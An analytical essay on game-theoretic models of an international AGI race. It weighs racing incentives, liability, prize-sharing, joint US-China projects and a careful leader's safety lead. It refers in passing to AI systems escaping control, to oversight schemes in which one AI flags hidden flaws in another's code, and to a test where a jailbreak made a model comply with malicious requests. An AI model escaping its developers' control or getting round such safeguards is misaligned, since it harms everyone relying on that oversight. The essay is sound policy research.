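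Some company heads describe their preferences similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, but a firm that wanted to race regardless of what its competitors did would not need an agreement.

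### How much does the winner gain?

Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because a system at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that militaries have been slow to turn earlier general-purpose technologies into dominance. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies stood at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. A rapid burst of self-improvement might create a larger lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody remained in control of the leading system.

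They use these doubts to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than restraint. Both give 3 against a restrained rival, and against a racing one, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. They get an assurance game only by also raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. In that game, a state should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will. The argument therefore depends at least as much on what cooperation could achieve as on doubts about the prize.

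Reducing the winner's prize has surprisingly little effect in Tan's formula. If the follower kept a quarter of the value of AGI, the lower threshold would rise only from 1.1 to 2.2. But Tan's game ends with the first deployment, and a follower that the winner does not dominate can still deploy its own system. If that system can cause a catastrophe too, the cancellation fails.

### When holding back reduces the risk

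In the running example, suppose each state's system independently carries the same risk of catastrophe, and both systems are finished if both states race. A state that joins the race still has an even chance of coming out ahead if both systems are safe, but it adds the risk from its own system to the risk from its rival's. It does better by staying out if the risk from each system is above 7/(D + 3), which is 6.8 per cent if D is 100 and 0.7 per cent if D is 1,000. In this case, a greater catastrophe deters a state even when its rival is certain to race.

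The same is true if a second racer adds danger by encouraging haste. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. With D at 100, joining it is worthwhile unless that would raise the risk above 20.8 per cent. With D at 1,000, the limit is 15.6 per cent. The catastrophe cancels completely only if the risk is exactly the same in both cases, and the larger D is, the less the two risks have to differ before the difference decides the matter. (If the state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, however, a larger D gives it more reason to race, an effect Tan calls the "saviour premium".)

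Roussel and colleagues' model breaks the cancellation too, because a state that pauses there may still win safely.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a longer race in which holding back gains time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. If that firm slows down, the danger is lower until its rival catches up, so its conduct matters even if the rival never slows.

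When the disaster rate is the same at every point beyond the safety threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, at least if their strategies depend only on the current state of the race. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with safety. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival certain to keep racing. If faster safety research raises g to 0.75, both cutoffs fall by half.

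The middle range resembles the assurance game, and the top range contradicts the claim that the danger cannot deter anyone once a race has begun. But unlike Tan's states, Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits when they are behind and can catch up, so a leader that slows for a month doesn't lose everything. Slowing down would be much harder to justify if a month's delay meant permanent subjection.

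Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, so a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before anyone notices. Racing is then always an equilibrium, but above the upper cutoff a joint slowdown is also still an equilibrium, however long the delay.

### Would a warning shot help?

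Some researchers hope that a limited disaster, or warning shot, would frighten states into cooperating before a worse one. Tan's examples include a trading system that causes a global financial crash, a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals, and terrorists who use an open AI model to make a new pathogen. Tan predicts that none of these would stop the race by itself. States might raise their estimates of D, but D would still cancel out. A state that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's might even speed up.

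The prediction holds for a state that is sure its rival will deploy, but a warning shot could help prevent that certainty. With V at 15 and D at 100, deploying alone is worth 2.5, so even a state that trusted its rival would be tempted to break a pact. If an accident convinced both states that D was 200, deploying alone would be worth −7.5, and neither would want to break the pact as long as the other kept it. They would still have to coordinate, and a public accident could also help with that, since each government would know that the other had seen it.

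An accident that only one side knew about would do much less. A government that hid a serious loss of control might become more cautious itself, but its rival would have no reason to expect this. The type of accident also matters, because a pathogen made by terrorists with AI's help would show that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, which a government might take as a reason to reach AGI before its enemies.

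### Making the winner pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is private liability, which would add a cost for the leader that the follower does not share. A regulator would require developers to post collateral in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment, and they would lose it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any disaster, because nobody could collect it after an extinction.

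*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which only the winner bears the risk of disaster. Its payoffs show why a private loss deters more than a shared one. A player who always develops safely expects a payoff of 59 against another safe player and 5.4 against an unsafe one. Before allowing for the chance of losing everything, an unsafe player expects 121.6 against a safe player and 68 against an unsafe one. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once that chance reaches 51.5 per cent, and above 92.1 per cent safe development is the better reply even to an unsafe rival. If the disaster also wiped out the safe player's 5.4, unsafe development would be the better reply to an unsafe rival at any risk below 100 per cent.

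Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, because a catastrophe costs the two states 2D between them. In the example, a liability of 200 would raise the lower threshold from 1.1 to 23.3, the point at which deployment benefits the two states combined. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller amounts would still help.

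The required sum may be smaller than that. Tan's formula charges the liability only if the system turns out to be misaligned, a 10 per cent chance in the example. But under the proposed rule, a state forfeits the collateral for any uncertified deployment, whether or not anything goes wrong. A sure loss of 20 deters a state as much as a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, so collateral of 20 would be enough. It is less clear who would hold it, since no regulator has authority over the United States and China. Tan also concedes that a state expecting total dominance might willingly forfeit the money. The certificate's reliability would also depend on the quality of the tests used to grant it.

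The second remedy is to share the prize. One way to do this is a windfall clause, which is a commitment to distribute much of the profit from AGI. If each state received half no matter who finished first, neither would gain by winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a guaranteed share has the same effect as reducing enmity because it makes a rival's success less bad.

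The loser's share has to be large. With the numbers in the example, the follower would need 47.6 per cent of the value of AGI to raise the lower threshold to 23.3. The required share approaches half as D grows.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. In an illustrative model, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule limiting their research would stretch it to 69 months. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. At a 25 per cent chance, it closes 69 per cent. Both figures assume that the contest is removed before the other cause of haste, and averaging over both orders reduces them to 65 and 44 per cent.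 Sharing the prize would therefore reduce the risk substantially, but labs would still go faster than the common rule allows.

Tan expects inspections to work only for part of the race. While they show that the laggard is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. Once they show that the leader is about to finish, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing. But the laggard has to believe that it will receive its share. If AGI makes the winner as dominant as Tan assumes, nobody could force the winner to share, and the laggard would have little reason to trust a promise made before the race unless both states already had some control over the system.

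## When does the risk favour a joint project over going alone?

States could build AGI together, each holding some control from the start, instead of relying on a winner's promise to share the prize. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the United States and China would both do best to jointly back the world's best AI lab. But a member can leave, and the danger of AGI alone is not enough to keep it in. It will stay if the joint project is sufficiently safer than whatever would happen if it left.

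### How much safer must a joint project be?

Write q1 for the risk of catastrophe if a state goes alone, q2 for the risk in a joint project, and k for the member's share of the prize. The two choices are worth:

- going alone: (1 − q1) × W − q1 × D
- joint project: (1 − q2) × kW − q2 × D

A member of a joint project gets only part of the prize, but a catastrophe harms it as much as if it had gone alone. The table uses the running example's values, with the member getting half the prize. It assumes for now that the other members stop building if one leaves.

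| Risk alone | Risk in joint project | Going alone | Joint project | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 5.6 | 0.8 | Going alone |
| 8% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.8 | Going alone |
| 10% | 4% | −1 | 0.8 | Joint project |
| 15% | 8% | −6.5 | −3.4 | Building nothing |
| 15% | 15% | −6.5 | −10.75 | Building nothing |

When a joint project and going alone carry the same risk, going alone is better by (1 − q)(1 − k)W. The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, as it did in Tan's model. At a 15 per cent risk a state should build nothing, but if it builds AGI anyway, it does better alone because it gets the whole prize instead of half.

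If a joint project carries a 4 per cent risk, going alone is worse only if its risk exceeds about 8.4 per cent. Members would leave even a perfectly safe joint project if they could go alone at a risk below 4.5 per cent. A worse catastrophe makes a small safety advantage more valuable. With D at 1,000, a perfectly safe joint project is better once the risk of going alone exceeds 0.5 per cent.

The joint project also has to be better than building nothing. A member that gets half the prize but bears the full loss breaks even at a risk of 4.8 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for a state that keeps the whole prize.

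These results depend heavily on k, and the members' shares need not add up to one, since two countries can both use a cure for cancer. If each could enjoy 90 per cent of what a lone winner would get, a joint project with a 4 per cent risk would be better than going alone at any risk above 4.9 per cent. If the prize is mostly dominance over the other country, there is almost nothing to share. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI system of their own. A consortium could expose sensitive research, constrain their military and weaken the Party's control, so they might place very little value on even a generous share.

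### What happens when a member leaves?

If one member leaves a joint project, the others may well keep building. Suppose the departure starts an even race. If nothing goes wrong, each side can expect 3 from the race, whereas a member's half of the prize is worth 5. At a risk of 4 per cent either way, the race is worth −1.12 and membership 0.8, so a state should stay even though the joint project is no safer. Leaving would be better only if the race carried a risk below 2.1 per cent, about half that of the joint project.

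A race would probably be more dangerous than that. If the risk were 8 per cent, a race would be worth −5.24. A member might face a 4 per cent risk if it could go alone without starting a race, but an 8 per cent risk if its exit started one. It should then stay in the joint project if it thought its exit was more than 44 per cent likely to start a race.

A more dangerous race doesn't always do more to deter members from leaving the joint project. Once one member has left, the other can race or yield. Yielding to a lone project with a 4 per cent risk is worth −7.84, which is better than racing if the race carries a risk above 10.5 per cent. Above that level, the states are in a game of chicken, and a member might leave because it expects the other to yield.

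Members with unequal chances of winning the race also need unequal shares of the prize. Suppose the race and the joint project both carry a 4 per cent risk, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. The leader's expected payoff from leaving is 2.9, so it needs at least 72 per cent of the prize to stay. The laggard's expected payoff from the race is −5.2, and it would be better off in the joint project even with no share. Many splits would therefore keep both in the project, but an equal split would drive the leader out.

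Published proposals give some idea of the shares that states might accept. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and votes. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 per cent. If equity were a fair measure of k, a United States with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race would stay in a project with a 4 per cent risk only if the race carried a risk of more than 5.8 per cent.

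The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting foreign governments, including strategic rivals, buy shares in a favoured company, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. In the running example, at a risk of 4 per cent, a 20 per cent share is worth −2.1 to a rival. The rival would do better if nobody built AGI, but if the company were going to build it anyway, buying the shares would be better than staying out, which is worth −7.8.

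Smaller countries can also make going alone less attractive for the United States. Forethought's proposal points out that suppliers could withhold advanced chips or the machines that make them, or start a rival programme modelled on Airbus. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that allies shut out of an American project could pool their resources in one of their own, which would at least slow the American project relative to China's. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models. The threat of a rival programme may persuade Washington to share control, but if it doesn't and the allies go ahead, the race gains another competitor.

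Members would be more tempted to leave as the project neared completion, because one that seized a nearly finished system could win before anyone else could start again. Forethought's proposal would therefore give every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. It would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. The author concedes that Washington might not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

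A notice period could also help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that limits training, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. In a joint project, the same period would give the remaining members some time to prepare, provided the departing state gave notice before it took the system.

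### Would a joint project be safer?

The main argument for a joint project is that, with no serious rival, it could stop without being overtaken. In its proposal, Forethought sees value in being able to pause even for a few months at a time while AI is improving itself rapidly. It expects safety work to speed up greatly once AI systems can do the research, so extra time would be worth most at that stage. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look to laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens for models of how to run a joint AI lab.

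Pooled research could also help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, which might attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think joint safety research might succeed even if states cannot agree to build AGI together. Proposals for an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy, but every state gains if its rival knows how to keep control of a superintelligence.

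But publishing safety research can weaken a joint project. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent for a state going alone and 4 per cent in the joint project, which is enough of a difference to keep a member in. If the project publishes findings that halve both risks, going alone is worth 4.5 and membership 2.9. A member that expected no race would then leave, and the world would face a risk of 5 per cent instead of 4. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing the safety findings while members own the commercially valuable ones collectively or license them cheaply. That would give states a reason to stay without keeping safety work secret.

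The argument about rivals assumes that a joint project would not have any. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, while its members enforce a global moratorium on everyone else. They do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible. *Taking control* (2023) explicitly relies on a global cap on computing power to keep the consortium out of a race. The memo *A CERN for AI is a distraction* would support joint development if it came with a credible pause, but otherwise prefers an international inspection agency.

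Some other proposals would leave rivals outside, at least at first. Forethought proposes a project whose founding members are all democracies, with China encouraged to join later. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a "CERN for AI", a transparent civilian project named after the European physics laboratory, which would become the leading developer over time. Until then, it would compete with the companies and states already ahead of it.

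A coalition against China could make the race worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western developers merged. Combining their computers would speed up progress and might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal the model. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. Under Forethought's international plan, progress would be faster, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, but members would have more control over the later stages. This would be worthwhile only if they used that control to slow down.

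Divided authority can make a project safer or more dangerous, depending on the voting rule. Suppose a system has a fatal flaw, and each of two members has an independent 60 per cent chance of spotting it. One state acting alone would miss it 40 per cent of the time. If either member can halt the project, the flaw gets through only 16 per cent of the time, but if both must agree to halt it, the figure is 64 per cent. In Forethought's plan, deploying a model requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so a minority could block a release. Most other decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself. The deployment rule would help less against a system that escaped during development.

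More members could also make the system harder to protect. A merged project has fewer security systems to defend than several separate ones, but it may have more people and buildings, and it is a more attractive target. If a rival steals the weights, the project is back in a race. Competing developers also have some incentive to examine each other's systems and publish safety work, which members of a joint project would lose. The 2024 analysis concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. An international project might reduce that danger by giving other governments a check on the US government.

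Much of the case for joint projects compares them with a race, which is the right comparison if a member's exit would start one. But a state that could leave without starting a race could also take its time, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project run by the US government alone. Compared with a careful lone project, a joint one has only two advantages, pooled research and members' checks on each other, and it brings bureaucracy and extra security problems. The advantages and disadvantages could plausibly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

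Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* still tentatively favours such a project, but a note in it gives two reasons why its author has become more hesitant. AI's improvement of its own software may be less explosive than the author once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both would reduce the risk outside a joint project, and so weaken the reason to join one.

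States could also gain time without merging their projects. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the United States and China verify a ban on runaway self-improvement and spend a decade working cautiously on alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Such an agreement would avoid the problems of running a joint laboratory, but each country would keep a project it could speed up again.

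### Paying a laggard with technology

A leader might prefer to keep control of AGI and compensate its rival for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing transformative AI and the leader shares lesser discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

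In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of "basic" AI. Each period of research reduces a state's payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery that advances the leader may be the transformative breakthrough, which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side cheats, the bargain ends permanently. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

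Whether the two sides accept the bargain depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In one example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the winner of the race gains 1 per period and the other side loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. The bargain works only at a gap of two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the loss is 1 instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore help the two sides cooperate.

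The outcome also depends on the value of basic AI. When it is low, a laggard far enough behind drops out even if it receives nothing. When it is very high compared with the harm from failures, both states race, however large the gap between them. More harmful failures make the leader more willing to share, even with a distant laggard, because the laggard's experiments endanger both states. The case for a bargain therefore rests on the danger that a second developer adds, not on danger that would exist anyway.

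Paying a laggard to stop racing sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that accepts payments and stops its research falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing weakens until the leader has no reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology preserves the threat by keeping the gap between them constant. Payments work better in some other cases, particularly when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

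The bargain can survive poor monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but a failure would expose it, so cheating may not be worthwhile if failures are likely or severe, or if the breakthrough is far away. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries and instead expects the leader to share one at fixed intervals. The bargain can still hold, although a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share and end it. Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, but real rivals would probably face both.

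Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without something in return, so the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. But some studies have found that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek weapons, and AI discoveries might be even harder to restrict to civilian uses.

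The model leaves out the main danger in winning alone, which is that the winner could lose control of its own AGI. In the model, failures happen during research, and the breakthrough always benefits the state that makes it. If the breakthrough could itself escape control, the laggard would be trusting the leader with everyone's survival and would probably want a say in how carefully the leader proceeded. The bargain would still mean that the leader no longer had to outrun a rival.

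Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Stafford and Trager measure a lead in discoveries rather than months, so their model cannot show whether seven months is too small, too large or about right for the Goldilocks bargain. In their model, the bargain requires a low chance that any given discovery will be the breakthrough, so states would have to make the deal while AGI still seemed some way off.

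## Can a state escape the problem by trusting its own safety work?

A state that expects its own AGI to be safe has little reason to share control of it or to pay a rival to stay out. Most of the calculations so far have used the same risk of misalignment for both sides. If the risk depends on who builds AGI, a careful state winning alone could be safer than a race or a treaty that might collapse. Some people who make this argument take misalignment very seriously.

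### The case for a careful leader

Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described controlling AI systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a section of Situational Awareness. Developers at the time steered their models largely by having people rate the models' answers and reinforcing the behaviour that was rated highly. This method fails when people can no longer judge the answers. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a hidden security flaw.

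Aschenbrenner's plan was to start with systems only somewhat smarter than people, which improved versions of existing methods might align. For example, one AI could point out suspicious lines in another's code, so a person would have to check only those. If these systems proved trustworthy, millions of copies could work on aligning their successors. He feared that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, leaving very little time for this work.

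A lead over rivals would give a state some time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a country two years ahead could delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research, and still finish first, while a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety".

Suppose that a hurried project has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that each year of safety research halves the remaining risk. Tan similarly assumes that each period of research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. The other values are the same as in the running example.

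| Lead spent on safety | Risk of catastrophe | Value of a lone win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17.8% | −9.6 |
| 7 months | 13.3% | −4.7 |
| 12 months | 10% | −1.0 |
| 24 months | 5% | 4.5 |

If safety research halves the risk every year, a lone win becomes better than never building AGI after nearly 14 months of work, about twice the seven-month American lead that Finke estimated. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that stricter controls on chips, and on the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If research halved the risk every six months, seven months would be just enough. The argument therefore depends on both the length of the lead and the speed of safety research, which Aschenbrenner hoped automated researchers would make very fast.

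A careful lone project can also be the safest option even if it is far from safe. Suppose the project carries a 5 per cent risk, while a treaty would remove all risk if it held but lead to a race with a 20 per cent risk if it collapsed. The treaty is more dangerous for everyone if it has more than a one in four chance of collapsing. Aschenbrenner had little faith in an early treaty. He wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win, and then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

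Amodei has defended a similar strategy since 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, as quoted in *Why we (don't) need export control*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. In January 2025, as quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he expected that denying China millions of chips would produce a "unipolar world", at least temporarily.

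Amodei's more recent plan, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has stronger safeguards at home. It calls for outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The leading country would then not have to rely on its companies' opinions of their own work, but its government would still have to be willing to block the country's best model during a race.

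Some safety measures barely slow a leader down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety regulation would not make the United States lose its lead. But two of the main laws it discusses, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require companies to disclose information. A country could easily keep its lead under such laws and still lose it during a six-month halt.

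### Could faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might make war less likely. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she sees the main danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If development were quick and states could follow each other's progress through published tests and computing power use, they would have less time and less reason to misjudge one another.

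Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could warn leaders before they started a crisis by mistake, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or tracing the economic effects of sanctions. She acknowledges that a state might lose by being open while its rival stayed secretive, and that errors in the simulations could cause escalation.

Her argument is about war between states, but a shorter race also leaves less time to prevent misalignment. Suppose hurrying cuts the safety work in the table from two years to one. The value of a lone win then falls from 4.5 to −1, a loss of 5.5. If a war would mean a loss of 50, hurrying is justified only if the year it saves would have carried at least an 11 per cent chance of war. The forecasts would also be useful only if the AGI making them was trustworthy, which the missing year of research was supposed to ensure.

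Much of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, and states could be open about slow development too. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that the speed of competition is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so there may be no long period of uncertainty left to shorten.

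### How fear of catastrophe speeds up the race

A state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a second reason to finish first, besides the prize. Tan's saviour premium measures how much the expected loss from a catastrophe would fall:

D × (rival's risk − own risk).

Suppose a state puts its own risk at 5 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent. With D at 100, the premium is 15, more than the prize of 10. Finishing first is worth 4.5 to the state, and letting the rival finish first is worth −23.2. The premium accounts for more than half of the 27.7 difference.

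Because the premium is proportional to D, a worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to hurry. If D were 1,000, the premium would be 150, while the prize would still be 10. Tan concludes that the people most worried about AGI, and about their rivals' safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. In the model, with D at 100, a cost of 1 and a 90 per cent chance of alignment, two equally safe states start to prefer leading once AGI is worth 1.1. A state that thought itself one percentage point safer than its rival would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth almost nothing.

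The premium disappears if the rival is certain to hold back, because there is no dangerous project to forestall. But the premium greatly increases how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. With D at 1,000, a state that puts both risks at 5 per cent should hold back if it is at least 14 per cent sure that its rival will. If it puts the rival's risk at 20 per cent and its own still at 5 per cent, it has to be 67 per cent sure. Making the catastrophe worse pushes the 14 per cent threshold towards zero, but the 67 per cent threshold never falls below 60 per cent.

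Winning also requires that finishing first stop the rival from finishing later, and Tan's model assumes that it does. *Winning Arms Races* asks what a country would do with a one-year lead in AGI. The country might sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, seek approval for air strikes, share the technology, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. *Contain and verify*, whose author worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, similarly argues that the contest would not be over even if the United States built powerful AI first and safely.

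If the rival does finish later, the world faces the risks from both systems. If the careful state's system carries a 5 per cent risk and the rival's an independent 20 per cent, the total is 24 per cent, so the careful state has made the world more dangerous by going first. Going first brings the risk below 20 per cent only if the state has more than about a 21 per cent chance of stopping the rival, which a strong leader might well have. If the state's own risk is 15 per cent, the required chance rises to 71 per cent. A state that is only slightly safer than its rival therefore needs to be fairly confident that it can stop the rival without starting a war.

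### Is one side really safer?

Two rivals cannot each be safer than the other. If both put their own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 20 per cent, each believes its own win would be 15 percentage points safer, and at least one is wrong. Suppose the true risk is 15 per cent for both. Neither makes the world safer by finishing first, but both hurry because each believes it would. Each also values racing alone at 4.5 when the true value is −6.5, so each would break a pact that it ought to keep.

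Tan finds this kind of reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk founded xAI partly to counter what he saw as misaligned competitors. Tan also cites Altman's view that an American-led, democratic AGI is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives, but that view concerns how bad it would be to lose to a rival, and it could be true even if both sides' systems were equally safe.

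Confidence in one's own safety would do much less harm if both states agreed about who was safer. A state with a 20 per cent risk can expect −12 from finishing first, but −8.8 from letting a rival with a 5 per cent risk finish first. It would do better to give way, and this holds as long as losing safely is no worse than about −7.4. In this case, a safety test that both sides trusted could end the race.

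The available evidence suggests that American developers are more careful in some respects. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

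These tests measured whether models helped people do harm, and a model that refuses to help with a weapon might still have goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic also competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on their access to chips. Its figures are a good reason to worry about criminals using Chinese models, but they cannot show how the two countries would compare at controlling a superintelligence.

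The difference in risk might be small even if one side took far more care. *China won't win the AI race* describes the view that AGI will be so hard to control that countries are competing for "the privilege of killing everyone". If the risk were 90 per cent for a careful state and 95 per cent for a careless one, the careful state would still have a premium of 5. It could expect −89 if it finished first and −95.2 if its rival did. It would therefore prefer winning to losing, but both outcomes are so bad that it would have little reason to want a race.

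### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to be ready to devote a large share of their computing power to safety research during the most dangerous period, but he complained in 2024 that none had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. A year later, Brundage noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if other developers did so. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures explained part of the change, but Brundage pointed out that companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found.

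In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which could find and combine software flaws on its own, only to selected partners. This shows that a leading company will sometimes give up sales for safety. But limiting who can use a model is much easier than stopping work on the next one, which Aschenbrenner's plan might require a leader to do.

Anthropic is probably right that a very close race would make companies and governments less careful. A longer lead makes it easier for the leader to pause, but doesn't give it more reason to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

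Aschenbrenner's plan also relies on the same lead both to provide time for safety research and to persuade China that it cannot win. In the earlier example, a country with a two-year lead that spent 14 months on enough safety work to make winning alone worthwhile would have only ten months left. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months might be decisive if AI improved fast enough, so ten could be enough. But fast improvement would also make the safety work much harder.

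A leader might also misjudge how far ahead it is. Suppose it thinks it has a two-year lead but suspects that a secret rival project, which would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, may be only one year behind. If it spends two years on safety, its expected payoff is 4.5 if its lead is real and −23.2 if the rival finishes first. If it spends just under a year, it finishes first either way, and its expected payoff is about −1. Spending less time on safety is better if the chance of such a rival is above 20 per cent. But the leader would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 5, and might learn afterwards that there had been no such rival. The openness that Kreps recommends would help, at least if it showed that the rival really was far behind.

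AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because there may be no sudden breakthrough that the leader can keep to itself. Gradual progress would give everyone more time to find and fix safety problems, but it would also leave the safest developer unable to stop others from building their own systems.

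### Can a developer know its own risk?

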